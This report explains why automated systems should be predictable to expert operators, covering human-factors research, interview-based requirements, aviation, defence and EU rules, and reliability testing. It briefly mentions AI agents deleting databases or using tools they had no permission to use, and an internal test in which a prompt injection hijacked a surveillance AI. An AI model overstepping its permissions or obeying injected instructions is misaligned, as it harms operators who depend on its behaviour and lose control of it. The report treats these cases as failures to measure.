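# Making automated systems predictable for expert operators: reliability, likely faults and alerts

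## What predictability means and why expert operators need it

An automated system is a machine or program that does a task a person would otherwise do. Examples include autopilots, chemical plant controllers, programs that read medical scans, air-defence batteries and AI agents that write software. Most of these systems have an operator, a domain expert who uses or supervises the system and is responsible for the result. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have spent more than forty years studying what operators need to know about these systems. Operators obviously need to know how often a system is right. They also need predictability, which is how well they can tell beforehand what the system will do and when it will fail.

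A small calculation shows why the two differ. Suppose two systems each handle 1,000 cases and get 100 wrong. The first fails in all 100 of its foggy cases and in no others. The second fails at random, so nothing about a case helps predict whether the system will get it wrong. An expert has time to check 100 of the 1,000 cases and corrects any errors in them.

With the fog system, the expert checks the foggy cases and corrects all 100 errors. With the random system, no choice of 100 cases is better than any other. The expert would find and correct ten errors on average, leaving 90, so 9% of all cases would still be wrong. To remove the rest, the expert would have to check every case, and the automation would then save work only if checking took much less effort than doing the task.

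Most real systems fall in between. Suppose the expert can pick out a suspicious tenth of the cases, and the system gets half of those wrong. Checking them removes 50 errors and leaves 5% of cases wrong. In general, if a system's error rate is *e*, and a share *r* of its errors is in the cases the expert checks, the remaining error rate is *e* × (1 − *r*). Better reliability lowers *e*, while better predictability raises *r* for a given amount of checking.

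The sums make the fog system look better than it is, because they assume that the expert notices the fog in time, can do the task in fog, and knows about the weakness. A fault with a regular cause can still look random to someone who has never heard of it. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* gives the example of a targeting camera. If tests reveal that the camera may mistake trees for civilians, soldiers know to look for that error. But if an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of radiators for people, and that never happened in testing, they have no reason to doubt it until the shooting is over.

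Reliability is the probability that a system does its intended task correctly for a stated period and under stated circumstances. The circumstances matter a good deal. The two imaginary systems are both 90% reliable overall, but the fog system is 100% reliable in clear weather and useless in fog, while the random system is 90% reliable in both.

Trust should likewise rise and fall with the system's actual reliability in the circumstances at hand, in which case it is calibrated. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines trust as the attitude that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone who is vulnerable reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain. An operator who trusts the fog system 90% in all weathers matches its average reliability, but is slightly too wary in sunshine and far too trusting in fog. In Lee and See's terms, this trust lacks temporal specificity,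 because it does not follow moment-to-moment changes in what the system can do.

Relying on automation too much or too little causes problems. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

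Complacency is people's tendency to monitor an automated system less closely than they should once it has worked well for a while. But Lee and See report one explanation, from the psychologist Neville Moray, that operators who watch only part of the time may have struck a sensible balance between the effort of watching and the chance of a failure. An operator can reasonably look away from the fog system on a clear day, but there is never a good time to look away from the random system.

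### Predictable behaviour and foresight about the situation

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, has tried to put this into a form that engineers can build to. Its *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) condenses the research into general requirements and gives an interview method for fitting them to a particular job. Predictability is one of the guide's ten themes, and the guide uses the word in two senses.

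A system is predictable when it acts as the operator expects. To make that possible, it has to communicate its goals, abilities and limitations. McDermott and colleagues rightly distinguish predictable behaviour from dependable behaviour, which they define as "consistent and effective". For example, a system that always fails in fog is predictable in those conditions but not effective.

The other sense of predictability is foresight about the situation, where the system helps the operator see what is coming in the world outside it. The guide's interview notes include a remark from an Army planning project that the hardest thing is to predict what the enemy will use and where, given the terrain and the weather. A planning tool that helped with this would support predictability in the second sense, even if the tool itself sometimes behaved oddly. A thermostat is predictable only in the first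 sense, because anyone can tell what it will do but it doesn't help them forecast the weather.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. An operator who is often surprised by the system needs to learn more about it or use a different one, while an operator who is often surprised by events needs better forecasts. Still, predicting when a system will fail usually takes both kinds of knowledge. To predict a failure at six o'clock, for example, an operator has to know that the system fails in fog and that fog will come in at that time.

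### From monitoring to mutual predictability

Automation makes it harder for operators to monitor a system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge (1983) gave the classic explanation in *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper on process plants and flight decks. Designers automate whatever they can, Bainbridge observed, and leave the operator with these two jobs. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Skills also decay without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may be an inexperienced one by the time an emergency occurs, when the task is likely to be harder than usual.

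Another difficulty is that when a company installs a computer because it decides better and faster than a person, the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", and the difficulty has grown as machines have become more powerful.

Two of the remedies in Bainbridge's paper would make the system more predictable. The first is that automatic systems "should fail obviously", because a good controller compensates for a developing fault and so hides the trend until it is beyond control. The second is that when a person must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer should make them by methods, and at a speed, that the person can follow, even if a different method would be technically more efficient. Bainbridge accepted that predictability can reduce performance, and later research has not eliminated this trade-off.

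Advice on "graceful degradation" has since changed, at least in wording. Bainbridge warned against this gradual decline in performance because it makes failure harder to spot. McDermott and colleagues require systems to degrade gracefully so that operators have time to recover. A slow decline that the operator can see would satisfy both.

Bonnie Muir, a researcher on process control, adapted a model of close personal relationships to explain how operators come to trust a machine. In that model, people first learn to anticipate each other's behaviour, then count on each other's consistency, and finally have faith in each other. On this view, trust in a machine should also begin with predictability. Muir and Moray tested the idea in 1996 on a simulated pasteurisation plant, and the results suggested the opposite order, with faith first. *Revisiting Trust in Machines* proposed to re-examine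 that reversal.

Lee and See's plausible explanation is that the operators had read a description of what the automation was for, so they could trust its purpose before they had seen much of its performance. If trust depends on whatever information is available, a new operator's confidence may rest largely on the maker's description and little on knowledge of when the system fails.

In experiments by Muir, Moray and others, a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large fault that produced a constant error. Lee and See conclude that a fault's predictability affects trust as much as its size does. Operators can work out a way of handling a systematic fault, and they will go on using a faulty system if they knew about the fault beforehand. Much of this evidence comes from simplified simulations, and it concerns trust rather than how well operators perform with the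 system. But it suggests that operators already treat the fog system and the random system differently, as they should, given the arithmetic.

In their review, Lee and See themselves shifted the designer's aim from increasing people's trust in the system to matching that trust to what the system can do. For that, operators need information about the system's performance (what it does and has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why someone built it). Performance includes reliability and predictability. McDermott and colleagues later included a related requirement, that designers make faults predictable to promote calibrated trust.

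In the same year, *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) argued that a machine working in a team with people must be reasonably predictable and reasonably able to predict them. People who work together can plan their own actions only if they can predict what the others will do, and skilled teams learn to do this through long experience of one another. Automation on flight decks often fell short of this, leaving pilots to wonder what it was doing, why, and what it would do next. It could also hide a failure, as Bainbridge had warned. An autopilot, for instance, may quietly compensate for ice on a wing until it nears the limit of what it can correct, then hand a badly unbalanced aircraft to a crew who had no idea that anything was wrong.

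Klein and colleagues also noticed that designers' goals of adaptability and predictability conflict. The more readily a system adapts to its operator and surroundings, the harder it may be to predict, because its behavior can change after the operator has learned it.

### What is particular to experts

Predictions are most useful to someone who can act on them. Lee and See describe a study of a vehicle navigation aid in which errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a city they knew than in one they did not. Drivers who know the streets can find their own way, but drivers who are lost may have to follow the aid even if they distrust it.

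A pilot can fly the aircraft and a radiologist can read the scan, so they can act on a warning that the system is about to become unreliable. But they need the warning early. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over in seconds can't do this and must act on minimal information. Predictability gives experts time to prepare, which monitoring alone does not.

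Experts also know things about the domain that the system may not. One person in the MITRE interviews wanted to be able to override a route analysis on the word of the intelligence officer, who might know that a dry creek bed becomes impassable after three days of rain. An operator who knows this, and knows that the system treats creek beds as passable, can predict when its routes will be wrong. Knowing how the system treats creek beds would be of little use to someone who had never moved a column of vehicles across country. Operators also have to maintain their expertise. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) repeats Bainbridge's point that supervisors of automation cannot be unskilled, since they would not know what to look for and could not take over effectively.

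Predictability also matters for responsibility, because it is hard to hold operators to account for a failure that nobody could have told them to expect. McDermott and colleagues argue that because people are ultimately accountable for how the system performs, they must be able to stop it, redirect it or override it. Operators seem to feel this responsibility. In another simulated pasteurisation plant, people's decisions about handing over a pump depended on whether they thought a machine or a colleague would run it, although the same automatic controller ran it in both cases. Lee and See suggest that operators may regard responsibility as shared with a colleague but as theirs alone when the partner is a machine.

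Experts can still become complacent. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the empirical studies and found complacency in both novices and experts. It appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention, as they do in most cockpits and hospital wards. Simple practice does not overcome it. Experts are also prone to automation bias, in which people miss a problem because an imperfect decision aid did not flag it, or do the wrong thing because the aid recommended it. This happens both in teams and alone, and neither training nor instructions prevent it.

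If experts' attention is scarce, it makes more sense to ask for less of it and say where it should go than to tell them to pay more. An operator who knows about the fog has to be alert in a tenth of cases, while an operator of the random system has to be alert in all of them, indefinitely. This is a reason to make systems predictable, but it doesn't guarantee that operators will be alert when they need to be, because a long run of clear days may lead them to ignore the fog when it arrives.

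### Inventive systems and watchful adversaries

A sceptic might object that predictability is the wrong thing to want from a capable system, because much of the system's value lies in doing what its operator would not have thought of. McDermott and colleagues want automation to suggest solutions that people may not have considered, but they also require its behaviour to match the operator's expectations "under all circumstances". Read literally, the two conflict. They allow for this in their guide, noting that its requirements may contradict one another because no single system has to meet them all.

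Operators need to foresee a system's outcomes and limits, but not its every move. An engineer supervising an AI agent doesn't need to predict how it will fix a bug, but does need to know how often such fixes hold up, which kinds of bug the agent can't fix, and that it will leave the customer database alone. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study of military AI for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), similarly distinguishes whether a system will perform as well as it did before from whether anyone can anticipate its particular actions. It also separates the requirement that a system do what people expect (predictability) from the requirement that it do so for reasons people can understand (understandability). How much of each a weapon needs depends on the particular use, and *Mystery Machines*, UNIDIR's announcement of the study, conceded that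 it was not yet clear how to measure or enforce such a threshold.

This reply works best where the operator can judge the outcome easily and in time, as the engineer can by running the tests before the fix goes live. A commander cannot try out a strike and then take it back, so Bainbridge's demand for methods a person can follow still applies there, no matter how much efficiency is lost.

The reply also depends on somebody knowing the limits. In a follow-up report, *Known Unknowns*, Holland Michel (2021) argued that autonomous systems cannot always be expected to perform in the field exactly as they did in testing, and that they are liable to failures that are both inevitable and impossible to anticipate. If most failures were like that, operators would have something close to the random system. But people can foresee the kind of situation that leads to a failure without foreseeing the failure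 itself. Even if nobody had thought of the radiators, a crew could know that the sensor had never been tried in a heated building and be on guard there.

The other objection is that in a conflict, an adversary may also be able to predict whatever the operator can, and so evade a predictable weapon or guard. Part of the answer is that a system can be predictable to its operator without being predictable to an adversary. A patrol robot can choose its route at random each night so that an intruder can't anticipate it. The operator can manage without knowing the route, and still knows that the robot will stay inside the fence and return before the battery runs low. Test results and lists of known faults can also stay secret.

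Predictability can still help an opponent, who may find a system's weak spot by probing it. An opponent who can choose the moment will attack in fog or make smoke, and the fog system will then be wrong nearly every time instead of one time in ten, while the random system's error rate stays at one in ten in any weather. Hiding the fog system's weakness from its operators would not help them, since the opponent may find it anyway. Operators who know about the weakness can take the system out of service when smoke appears, whereas a crew who know only that it is right 90% of the time will leave it running.

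## Finding out what operators need to anticipate

The engineers who build a system may not know which of its weaknesses matter, because they don't do the operators' job. Smoke, for example, matters a great deal to an air-defence crew but hardly at all to a radiologist. When asked, few operators can say offhand what they need to predict, and experts often answer vaguely to avoid boring the interviewer. McDermott and colleagues therefore start with the expert's job and come to the machine's faults later.

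The method is a form of cognitive task analysis, a family of techniques for finding out what decisions people make at work and what they know when making them. Interviewers talk to experts, sort the notes by theme and turn them into requirements for the developers. The interviewers should learn the vocabulary of the job beforehand and choose experts who have recently done the job or trained others in it.

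The guide sets a minimum of three to five experts per role, so a system for a pilot, a co-pilot and a mission manager needs at least nine interviews. McDermott and colleagues recommend more, which reduces the chance of missing a fault. If one expert in five has run into a particular fault, the chance that none of three experts has met it is 0.8³, or about 51%. With five experts it is still 33%, and it takes eleven to bring it below 10%. Three interviews will probably reveal what nearly everyone in the job knows, but they could easily miss less common knowledge.

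### The interview

Each interview lasts about 90 minutes, with 30 for introductory questions and 60 for the "knowledge audit", a set of questions that ask for short, concrete examples.

The interviewer begins with a brief, standard summary of the planned system, detailed enough for the expert to imagine using it. In the Army planning project, the system was software that could read a plan drawn on a digital map, simulate it and alert staff when new information might affect the mission. The guide also advises interviewers to reassure experts that the system will not replace them, which interviewers should do only if it is true.

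Next, the expert lists the three to five main tasks of the job and says which are the most mentally demanding. The interviewer uses the answers to choose later questions. If predicting outages is hard, for example, the interviewer can ask what an automated agent should report while it works on an outage forecast. The interviewer also asks how the expert uses existing automation and where it is unreliable, and listens for differences between how it was meant to be used and how the expert uses it.

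The interviewer then asks the expert for a real incident, such as a time when communications were poor or the expert lacked the information to make a decision. The full Critical Decision Method can take an hour on one incident, but here the interviewer only wants a quick example. When an expert has only an hour, McDermott and colleagues suggest shortening or dropping this step and the questions about existing automation. That seems a pity, since these parts of the interview rely least on imagination.

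The knowledge audit takes up the rest of the time. For many of its themes, the guide lists things that interviewers should listen for but not read out as questions. The list for predictability covers both the system and the situation.

Interviewers listen for how the system's reliability changes over time and in different circumstances, what its goals, abilities and limits are, which faults are likely, and how it keeps track of what the operator is trying to do. Elsewhere, the guide gives the example of a targeting system that is 98% accurate in dry weather but 93% accurate in rain, when it has more trouble finding targets. Another example is an automatic landing system certified for crosswinds of up to 10 knots, which a pilot should know not to rely on in stronger crosswinds.

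Interviewers listen for major changes in the situation and how to anticipate them, the kinds of events to expect, and the predictions that would be useful. They ask whether the expert is predicting minutes, hours, days or weeks ahead, and when the expert has needed historical information to judge what would happen next. For instance, a space operator has to know how a satellite typically moves to notice that it is doing something odd.

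Interviews with experts can identify the circumstances that matter for a system's reliability. For example, an expert can say that it often rains, that the job continues in the rain, and whether a drop in reliability from 98% to 93% would change how the crew works. But the expert cannot know how reliable an unbuilt system will be in the rain, so somebody has to test the system to get those figures.

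The guide lists four questions under predictability, but none is directly about faults. Questions about faults appear under other themes. One is whether the expert knows of conditions in which the present system gives unreliable information, as when communications fail in a canyon. Another, which McDermott and colleagues mark as especially productive, is about the subtle signs by which people learn to tell that things are going wrong. An interviewer interested in predictability should ask both.

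### The question about tripwires

One of the predictability questions is when the expert might want a tripwire, or automatic alert, and what it should report. For people who find this hard to answer, the guide gives the example of an airfare alert that notifies a traveller when the fare from Denver to New York drops below $300. The alert has a quantity to watch (the fare), a limit ($300) and a message, and it saves the traveller from checking the price every morning.

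A useful answer has the same parts and also says who should get the message. One comment from the Army interviews concerned alerts when fuel or ammunition reached certain levels. Another was that a change to orders concerning only one section should not alert the entire staff. Experts can say what to watch and who needs to know, but choosing a good limit usually takes data as well.

Experts who hear the airfare example will probably think of more alerts about events outside the system, but a tripwire can also monitor the system itself. For example, a hospital might want to know when radiologists start to disagree with a scan-reading program more often than they used to. To get answers like this, the interviewer can add a question from another part of the audit about what would show that something was wrong with the automated partner's performance.

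### Turning an answer into a requirement

After the interviews, the team combines the notes into one document per expert and labels each passage with the relevant themes, preferably no more than two or three. Passages about predictions, historical data, surprises or unexpected behaviour go under predictability. Each passage has to keep its context. For example, a developer can't use the answer "Yes, it takes into account the terrain" without knowing that the question was about how the software calculates movement times.

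In formal research, several people would label the same notes and measure how often they agreed. McDermott and colleagues consider this too slow for a typical development project and allow one person to label everything. That is practical, but one person's reading can then decide whether a remark counts as a need.

The team then takes one theme at a time and writes either requirements ("The autonomy shall...") or user stories, which describe who wants something, what they want and why. It can start from the guide's general requirements and make them specific, or start from the experts' remarks and group similar ones. In one user story from the Army project, a planner wants projections of fuel use, with any uncertainty in them, to plan resupply.

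This explains the need well, but it doesn't define what would count as failure. A testable version, with numbers made up for illustration, might read: "The system shall forecast each unit's fuel twelve hours ahead as a range no wider than a fifth of a tank, and the actual level shall fall inside the range in at least 90% of forecasts during a two-week exercise." Without the limit on width, a forecast of "somewhere between empty and full" would always pass.

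The guide's rule that a system must match the operator's expectations "under all circumstances" needs the same treatment. Nobody can list all circumstances, and the rule includes no number and doesn't specify which operators. For a tool that plans routes for columns of vehicles, a team might replace the rule with the requirements below. The numbers are again invented. In practice, they would come from the experts and the tests.

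| Circumstance | Requirement | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Travel by road, in dry weather or after 20 mm of rain in three days | Actual travel time is within 15% of the forecast on at least 95% of dry journeys and 80% of wet ones | Compare forecasts with 200 recorded journeys in each condition |
| A route crosses a creek bed after 20 mm of rain in three days | The tool warns the planner before approval in at least 99% of cases | Run 500 stored routes with such crossings and count the missing warnings |
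| The planner moves the departure time by five minutes and changes nothing else | The recommended route stays the same in at least 95% of cases | Run 500 pairs of requests |
| Planners who have finished the standard course see 20 new scenarios | At least nine planners in ten correctly predict, in 16 or more scenarios, whether the tool will give a warning | Thirty planners write down their predictions before the tool runs |

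Only the last row is a direct test of whether the tool matches its operators' expectations. The other rows make it easier for operators to form accurate expectations.

The rewritten rule also covers less than the original, since it doesn't apply in snow. A sensible addition would require the tool to warn the planner when a request falls outside its operating envelope, the range of circumstances for which someone has established a reliability figure. Snow is easy to recognise, but other departures from the envelope may not be. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, suggest such a warning but caution that the edge of the envelope could be difficult to detect. They also say that how to check an envelope is valid remains an open research question.

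### What practitioners asked for in 2026

Generative AI makes such requirements harder to write because the same input can produce different outputs. In March and April 2026, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues interviewed eighteen senior practitioners from fields including defence, telecoms, aviation, banking and government for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026). Most of them had a similar idea of a trustworthy system, which was one that performs its intended job, performs it the same way each time, and takes no other actions.

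An architect of defence surveillance systems described predictability as getting the same result from the same action, and only a small change in output from a small change in input. The architect said people will stop using a system that responds completely differently the second time. The architect also wanted the system to do nothing extra, such as contacting a secret server, but accepted variation in an AI model's wording as long as the facts were correct. A requirement for consistency should therefore specify which part of the output has to stay the same.

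A development lead at a company that makes crew-planning software for airlines described the "8 out of 10 correct" problem. If a system gets eight out of ten outputs right and nobody knows which eight, the operator has to check all ten or accept two errors. This is the random system from the earlier calculation, with twice the error rate. The problem is worse when outputs build on each other, because a plan that depends on five such outputs, with independent errors, has all five right only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

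If two of ten outputs were wrong and the system marked three as doubtful, including both errors, the operator could check three outputs instead of ten. An interviewer can ask experts how many doubtful cases they have time to check, and developers can use the answers as a target.

Customers find such targets hard to set. According to the surveillance architect, defence buyers accept in principle that success is no longer all or nothing, but "struggle to define" how much error is acceptable. An engineer who had worked on autonomous underwater vehicles said customers wanted an operator to press a button and have the vehicle go off, do its mission and come back. The engineer had to break that request into about 250 parts and take each one seriously, much like rewriting "under all circumstances".

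The engineer also said that colleagues had extended a vehicle's autonomy without repeating the controlled tests. The $5 million vehicle went off course after the third obstacle and triggered its own kill switch. This happened in a controlled environment, but it shows why a requirement has to specify which version and range of tasks the tests covered.

Bosch and colleagues chose senior architects and technical leads, and asked them about trust in general. Their study is good evidence that people who build and adopt these systems recognise the need for predictability, but weaker evidence of what an operator needs to know during a shift. For that, this report draws on the MITRE interviews.

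### Rules that already demand predictability

Some makers are legally required to make their equipment predictable. *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew* (14 CFR 25.1302, eCFR), a 2013 US rule for large aeroplanes, requires a company seeking approval for flight-deck equipment to show that trained crew can safely perform all the tasks the equipment is for. Where the equipment's behaviour matters to the operation of the aircraft, that behaviour must be "predictable and unambiguous", and the design must let the crew intervene.

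The maker must also give the crew the information they need for those tasks, clearly and in a way that suits the urgency. If safe operation requires it, the crew must be able to see how their actions affect the aircraft. *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013) is guidance on complying with the rule from the FAA, the US aviation regulator. It gives the aim as minimising errors that the design causes and helping crews detect and manage the rest. *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, part of the certification rules of the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), uses the same words about predictable behaviour.

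The aircraft rule doesn't require reliability figures, but it does base predictability on what qualified crew trained on the equipment would expect, so a system can comply even if it would confuse a passenger.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, requires testing to give sufficient confidence that a weapon system will work as anticipated in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The system must complete an attack within the time, area and other constraints that its commander and operators intend. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for more input.

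Under the directive, the interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, for example by showing which actions are theirs and which the system will perform. It must also give feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The military services must train operators in the system's capabilities and limitations, including those an enemy might exploit, and review that training periodically. They must also monitor for changes in the design or the surroundings that require new tests.

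These duties fall on the department and its services, so they affect manufacturers mainly through what the military orders. The directive leaves out unarmed platforms and cyber operations, and its key phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is not quantified. Its terms are also disputed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the definitions rather than overhauling them, when people could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant.

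The EU AI Act comes closest to the MITRE list, at least for the systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13, as adopted in 2024, requires the provider to supply instructions that give the system's purpose, its expected accuracy, any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy, foreseeable risks, and any changes the provider has planned in advance. Article 14 requires a design that lets overseers understand the system's abilities and limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and override or stop the system. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, and the provider must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions.

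These articles do not yet apply because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of 8 July, postponed them. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the high-risk duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI systems that form part of products covered by Annex I. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, according to the law firm Cobalt.

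The delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to write standards for complying with the Act. A provider that follows the published standards will be presumed to meet the duties they cover. Until the standards are published, "appropriate" accuracy is about as hard to test as "all circumstances".

The articles also have a limited reach. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, and the 2026 amendments moved machinery out of the full high-risk regime. The commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* explains that the European Commission must instead write the same high-risk requirements into the separate law on machinery. The instructions under Article 13 go to the organisation that deploys the system, so a nurse or dispatcher may never see them unless the employer passes them on.

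So a maker can't just copy a requirement from any of these rules. Under Article 13, for instance, the maker has to state the circumstances that affect accuracy, but somebody still has to find out which ones the operators will meet. Interviews are a good way to do that, though they have some limits.

### What experts cannot tell an interviewer

The main difficulty is that the experts are imagining a system they have never used. Their experience is with an existing system, which may have no automation, and they know the new one only from the interviewer's short summary. If the summary makes it sound more capable than it is, they will worry about the wrong things.

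Experts may also fail to foresee faults unlike any in their own work. A surveillance operator can warn that radios fail in canyons. But the surveillance architect in the study by Bosch and colleagues described an internal test in which a prompt injection (an input written to hijack an AI model's instructions) made the system talk about puppies instead of ships. It's hard to believe any operator would have listed that as a likely fault.

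Engineers can fill some of this gap by examining the design. Larwood and colleagues look at each point where the system and the person exchange information. They ask how often the system's output there is acceptable, whether the failures follow a pattern, whether the same input always gets the same response, and whether a small change in the input makes a large change in the output. They also ask how the system reports its confidence, and whether its performance declines gradually near the edge of its operating envelope.

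They tried this on an imaginary tool that recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. The questions showed that the recommended order might change too often, or take too long to understand. A controller might then ignore the tool, or follow it without understanding it. This is only an illustration, and it doesn't show that the method finds more faults than interviews do. But the two seem to complement each other, because an engineer can see that the landing order might keep changing, while a controller knows how many seconds there are to read it.

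The job also changes once the system arrives, so an interview answer that was accurate beforehand can be wrong later. A planner who works out routes by hand might say that warnings about creek beds are unnecessary, because any competent planner checks them. After a year of accepting the tool's routes, the same planner may have stopped checking. This is an example of Bainbridge's point that skills decay without use.

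McDermott and colleagues advise designers to expect automation to transform the operator's work, and to treat a design as a hypothesis about how people and technology will work together until evidence confirms or refutes it. Designers could reasonably treat the requirements the same way and interview the experts again after they have used a prototype. The guide illustrates its method with examples from real projects, but it doesn't compare systems built with these interviews to systems built without them. We therefore don't know how much the interviews improve predictability, though asking operators about their work is probably better than guessing.

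## Measuring how reliability varies with circumstances

The tests follow the interviews. Suppose a highways department uses a drone that photographs bridges and checks each image for cracks. It classifies 98% of images correctly in dry weather and 93% in rain, the same figures as for the targeting system in the MITRE guide.

If it is raining in 20% of the images, the average is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 93%, or 97%. In a wet season, with rain in 60%, the average is 95%. A manager who sees only the average might think the drone has deteriorated and send it for repair, although only the weather has changed.

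Averages can rank two systems in the wrong order. A rival drone might be right 97% of the time in dry weather and 92% in rain, making it worse than the first drone in both conditions. If its owner works in a county where only 10% of images are taken in rain, its average is 96.5%, higher than the first drone's 95% in the wet season. A buyer who compared the two averages would choose the worse drone. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

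Separate error rates for rain and dry weather are more useful than the average. The error rate is 7% in rain and 2% in dry weather, so if a fifth of the images are taken in rain, they contain 47% of the errors. Inspectors who checked only those images, and corrected every error in them, would cut the share of wrong judgements from 3% to 1.6%. Anyone can also use the two rates to work out the average for their own climate, which they couldn't do from the 3% average alone because the separate rates can't be recovered from it.

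### Defining failure and choosing circumstances

In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) adapt the methods of reliability engineering to AI and argue that a claim about reliability is valid only with a clear definition of failure, a stated operating envelope and documented evidence. To support such a claim, a tester has to define failure, choose the circumstances that matter, record how much the system was used, test it in each circumstance, and then write down the envelope.

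The department needs to count missed cracks separately from false alarms, because a missed crack could close a bridge, while a false alarm takes up a few minutes of an inspector's time. Overall accuracy doesn't separate the two. If 5% of images show a crack, a program that always answered "no crack" would be right 95% of the time, which is more often than the drone is right in rain.

Pan and colleagues also count some correct answers as failures, for example when an AI agent gets the right result with a tool it had no permission to use. They count it as a success when a system detects that it lacks support for an answer and passes the case to a person. That seems right, but it needs a limit, because a drone that referred every image to an inspector would never be counted as failing. The tester should report the share of referred cases next to the reliability figure.

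The list of circumstances to test comes from the operators and from engineers who know the design. Pan and colleagues recommend testing typical conditions first, then the boundaries where failures become more likely or more severe. Random testing may rarely reach those boundaries, so they suggest "accelerated" tests, which run the system through more cycles, corrupt its inputs or impose harsh conditions such as bad weather. For example, the highways department could hose down a bridge instead of waiting for rain to see how the drone performs on wet concrete. It would still need weather records to know how often the concrete is wet.

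Two kinds of weather, two levels of light and three bridge materials make twelve combinations, and each added factor multiplies that number. Testers can avoid testing every combination in full by using experimental designs that vary several factors at once, but they still have to leave out most of the possible circumstances.

Simulation is a cheap way to test a system in more circumstances, but it can miss the limits of real hardware. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic arm for catching space debris. Some of the arm's requirements appeared to hold in simulation, but tests on a physical testbed exposed the limits of the hardware. The paper also describes a drone that inspects underground mines, where there is no GPS. Its developers concentrated on whether it could retrace its path and land safely after a fault such as a lost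 signal. A team that tests a bridge-inspection drone only in the open air might never think to test for a lost signal, although the drone could lose its signal under a steel deck.

### Why a count needs a denominator

Testers also have to record exposure, meaning how many hours, miles or tasks the system has been through. Without it, they can't turn a count of failures into a rate.

Pan and colleagues show this with self-driving cars. Companies testing these cars on public roads in California report disengagements, which are occasions when a car leaves autonomous mode. The data run from December 2017 to November 2019, so they are a poor guide to today's cars, but the method is still useful.

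| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Estimated change in the rate per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −14% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +1% |

Waymo had the most disengagements of the four but the lowest rate per mile, because its cars had driven about 2.7 million miles. Zoox's cars had about a quarter as many disengagements in about 98,000 miles, a rate seven times as high as Waymo's.

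The last column needs more careful interpretation. Pan and colleagues first fitted a Poisson model, which assumes that events occur independently at a rate that depends only on the company, the month and the miles driven, so the variance of a monthly count equals its mean. In this model, Waymo's estimated decline was nearly two standard errors from zero, which looks like weak evidence of improvement.

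Waymo's counts varied about twice as much as the model allows, so Pan and colleagues multiplied the standard error by the square root of 2.03, which raised it from 0.011 to 0.016. This left the decline only 1.3 standard errors from zero, a difference chance could easily produce. The improvements at Cruise and Pony AI remained statistically significant after the same correction. Pan and colleagues conclude that the honest response to Waymo's data was to keep monitoring and not to report progress.

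Even a rate per mile is an average over circumstances. A company's rate would probably fall if it moved the same cars from city streets to quiet suburbs, and Pan and colleagues mention the mix of routes as one possible source of the extra variation. Disengagements are also an imperfect measure of failure. A nervous safety driver takes over more often than a relaxed one, and a dangerous manoeuvre isn't counted if nobody takes over.

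The problem is worse for AI agents, because hardly anyone publishes how much they are used. Ten reports of agents deleting databases might come from a thousand tasks or a billion. Pan and colleagues note that collections of incident reports can't yield failure rates without such figures, and they suggest counting task-hours or tool calls.

### How many tests are enough

With 50 images in each condition, the bridge drone would make one error in dry weather and three or four in rain, on average. Chance alone often produces a difference of that size. To tell two success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ apart, a tester needs roughly this many images in each condition:

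*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate, so that a test of two equal conditions would wrongly find a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it detects a real difference of this size four times in five. For 98% and 93%, *n* is about 266. Smaller differences require many more images, and telling 98% from 95.5% takes about 790 in each condition.

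These calculations assume that every image is an independent test, but twenty photographs of the same bridge are not independent. If errors on the same bridge have a correlation of 0.1, the tester has to multiply the sample by 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, which brings it to about 770 images from 39 bridges. If the department cares mainly about missed cracks, it needs 266 images that show cracks to detect the same difference. If one image in twenty shows a crack, it needs more than 5,000 photographs in each condition, unless it seeks out damaged bridges.

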